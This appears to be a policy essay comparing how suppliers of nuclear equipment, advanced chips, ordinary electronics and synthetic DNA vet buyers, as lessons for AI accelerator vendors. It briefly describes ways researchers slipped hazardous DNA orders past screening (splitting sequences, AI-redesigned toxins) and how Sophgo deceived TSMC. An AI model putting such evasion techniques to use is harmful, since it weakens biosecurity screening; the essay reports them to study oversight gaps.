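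Egypt ratified the Convention on Nuclear Safety in September 2023, almost six years after the contract, according to the IAEA's *Egypt, Arab Republic of*. In February 2026 it still had not joined the separate convention on spent fuel and waste. Rosatom may have literally kept its subsidiary's promise about the safety convention, because Egypt had signed that convention in 1994 and a customer's country has until the plant starts operating to join. A vendor that can comply by pointing to a customer's intentions doesn't have to change anything. The principles may have encouraged Egypt to ratify, but nothing in the record shows this, and Egypt had other reasons to reassure its neighbors and the IAEA.

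Schepers concludes that claims that Russian exports weaken nuclear standards have so far been unfounded, partly because other suppliers dealt with most of the same countries. The overlap also suggests that the companies that adopted the principles did not hold their customers to a noticeably higher standard than other suppliers did.

### Foundries and the Huawei chip

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of American export rules. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made part in a Huawei accelerator. The part matched a chip that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with links to the bitcoin-mining company Bitmain. TSMC informed the US government, and Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei.

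Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more for the mistake. It cited an estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that the foundry had made nearly three million chips of the matching design, which probably went to Huawei. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two of these chips, so three million would be enough for about 1.5 million accelerators. That is more than ten times the middle estimate of how many AI chips smugglers took to China in 2024, although each Ascend is slower than Nvidia's best chips. One customer that deceives a foundry can therefore obtain more AI chips than hundreds of smugglers.

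TSMC could see from the design files that Sophgo was ordering a large AI chip, but it had no reason to doubt the name on the order. In January 2025, BIS blacklisted Sophgo and issued a rule requiring foundries to presume that any logic chip made with an advanced process was a restricted AI chip. A customer could overcome the presumption in a few ways, for instance if the chip's designer was on an approved list, or if a trusted packaging company confirmed that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory. Because transistors can be counted with the right equipment, the foundry no longer had to guess at a customer's motives.

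### Ordinary chips in Russian weapons

After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies banned exports of many electronic components to Russia, and the big American chipmakers said they had stopped selling there. That August the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research group, published *Silicon Lifeline*, a study of 27 Russian weapons and military systems. It found at least 450 kinds of foreign components in them, most from American companies. Some of the parts had reached Russia before the ban, but others kept arriving through traders in places such as Hong Kong and Turkey.

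The Kyiv School of Economics estimated that Russia's imports of "battlefield goods" in the first ten months of 2023 were only about 10% lower than before the full sanctions. That figure includes goods from Chinese companies that never joined the ban, so the fall in Western parts was probably larger. Even so, this is a poor result for a ban that is law in more than 30 countries. Many of the parts cost a few dollars each, and manufacturers sell them through distributors to buyers they never meet.

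In September 2024 a US Senate subcommittee under Richard Blumenthal questioned executives from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments. Its staff report faulted the companies for auditing their export controls too rarely and for weak oversight of distributors. A second report in December criticized the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for having too few staff and relying too much on companies to police themselves. Both criticisms can be true, since a company has less reason to audit its distributors when the regulator is unlikely to check.

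Since March 2024, the European Union has required exporters of certain sensitive goods to most countries outside the EU to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts, with remedies if the buyer breaks it. This is one of the few laws that require a seller to impose terms on its buyer's later conduct. But it relies on the exporter to discover the breach, and a supplier of five-dollar parts usually won't.

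In December 2025 Ukrainian civilians sued AMD, Intel, Texas Instruments and the distributor Mouser in Texas over Russian attacks, accusing them of ignoring signs that resellers were passing chips to Russia. If a court decides that a chipmaker owes a duty to people injured by a distant buyer, someone harmed by a careless developer's model could cite the decision against a chip vendor. The Ukrainians still have the stronger case, because an export ban was meant to keep the parts out of Russia, while no ban covers sales to careless AI developers.

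### DNA made to order

Some companies make DNA to order from a sequence the customer sends them. In 2002 researchers in New York State reported building a working poliovirus from mail-order DNA. In 2006 a Guardian reporter ordered a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London home. In 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its members promised to compare every ordered gene with a database of dangerous organisms, check who the customer was, keep records for eight years, and report suspicious orders. The consortium has estimated that its members have about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

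The US government published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. A 2024 framework, which followed from President Biden's executive order on AI, would have required federally funded researchers to buy DNA only from suppliers that screened their orders. The government would have enforced this through the buyers, so it needed no new powers over the suppliers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline.

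To test how well the screening worked, MIT researchers ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, using simple tricks such as splitting the sequence and attaching harmless DNA to it. Of the 38, 36 shipped the pieces. The suppliers can fairly reply that short fragments are legal to sell and harmless on their own, but a careful attacker would order the same way and could then join the pieces together.

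A second test had a better outcome. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught an average of about 97% of the variants most likely to work. Outsiders could find this flaw and help fix it because the software returns a definite result for every sequence, whereas a reactor vendor's "reasonable judgment" can't be tested in a similar way.

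### What made vetting work or fail

| Case | Sellers | Can the seller trace the goods? | Shared standard | Regulator | Penalty for a careless seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leybold | Few | Yes, through installation and spare parts | IAEA inspections of the customer's country | German export office | Liability for a named executive |
| Reactor exporters | About a dozen | Yes, a reactor stays where it is | IAEA guidance, loosely worded | The customer's own, which may be new | None |
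| Advanced foundries | Very few | By design, but not after delivery | Transistor count, from 2025 | BIS | Large fines |
| Ordinary chips | Many, plus distributors | Rarely after the first sale | Lists of banned goods | BIS and European agencies, short of staff | Fines, if anyone finds out |
| DNA synthesis | Dozens | No, but the order itself shows the hazard | Consortium protocol | None that compels US suppliers to screen | Mostly reputation |
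| AI accelerators, for safety | Few | Yes, but location says nothing about testing | None for buyers | None for sellers | None |

The number of sellers matters because a refused buyer usually tries again. If each seller catches a bad order with the same probability, and the sellers don't talk to each other, then

Chance that somebody ships = 1 − (chance that one seller catches it)^(number of sellers)

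Suppose each seller catches 90% of bad orders. A buyer who tries every seller succeeds 27% of the time if there are three sellers and 98% of the time if there are 38. Even if each of the 38 caught 99%, the buyer would still succeed about a third of the time. Sharing information about refusals helps more than better screening, because the next seller then starts with a warning. Leybold had this advantage inside the company, where its records let it recognize the Indian order when it came back from Bangkok. The reactor vendors promised to inform each other, where appropriate, of serious proliferation concerns, but not of safety concerns.

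Having few sellers is not enough, though. A dozen reactor vendors could have enforced a strict standard, but there is no sign that they did. Nobody outside the group could check their judgments and punish bad ones. Leybold's promise was also voluntary, but its executive could be held personally liable under German law, and customers in Japan and America had already taken their business elsewhere. I think these pressures explain the difference better than the wording of the two promises, although Leybold is only one company and most of its peers made no such promise.

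Sellers also screened their buyers better when someone else had set the test. Leybold could ask whether the IAEA inspected all of a country's nuclear activities, and a foundry can have the transistors counted. But official tests can change for political reasons. Leybold refused to start India's furnace in 1992 largely because India had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2008, as Schepers describes, the governments of the main nuclear suppliers exempted India from their requirement for full inspections. Several of those governments hoped to sell India reactors.

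### Where AI accelerators match and where they differ

AI accelerator vendors are in a fairly good position to police their buyers on security because there are few vendors, each chip has a serial number, and large buyers need support for years. In these respects, accelerators are more like Leybold's furnaces than five-dollar microcontrollers. The Megaspeed case shows that vendors can still fail, but the Russian case suggests that such failures would be far more common if accelerators were as cheap and hard to trace as ordinary chips.

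It is harder to check whether a buyer uses goods safely than to check where the goods went. A DNA supplier can spot a dangerous sequence in an order before shipping anything. A foundry can examine a design, and an inspector can find that a pump is missing. But careful and careless laboratories order identical accelerators, so a chip vendor can't tell them apart by examining the goods.

The reactor vendors had the same difficulty, since a reactor looks the same whether or not its future operators will be careful. They dealt with it by asking about the buyer country's institutions, such as whether it had an independent regulator and a way to compensate victims. A chip vendor could similarly ask a large customer to show that it has the four layers of control in the White House accord, which include an outside auditor. Several of Nvidia's biggest customers signed that accord, so Nvidia would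 only be asking them for evidence of what they had already promised. But a reactor vendor can rely on an IAEA review of the answers, and no comparable body reviews AI developers.

Decoy orders like those the MIT researchers placed could also test chip vendors, but mainly on how well they check a buyer's identity. A researcher could invent a neocloud with suspicious owners and see which vendors offer to sell to it. Inventing a frontier developer with poor safety tests would be much harder, because there are so few frontier developers that a vendor would notice an unfamiliar one.

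Governments also supported refusal in the earlier cases. American officials urged Leybold not to start India's furnace, and allied governments wanted chips kept out of Russian missiles. The US government would probably object if a vendor turned away a leading American developer, because it wants American companies to stay ahead of China. The reactor vendors never faced as severe a version of this problem, since their principles concerned exports.

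The last difference is that nuclear vendors have more time to check a customer's promises. A plant takes years to build, so a vendor can sign a contract based on a promise and check whether the customer has kept it before the reactor starts. Egypt took almost six years to ratify the safety convention and still did so in time. A developer with a large cluster can pass 10^26 operations in about a month, so a chip vendor that accepted a promise to have safeguards "before operation" would have to check that the customer had kept it before delivering most of the chips.
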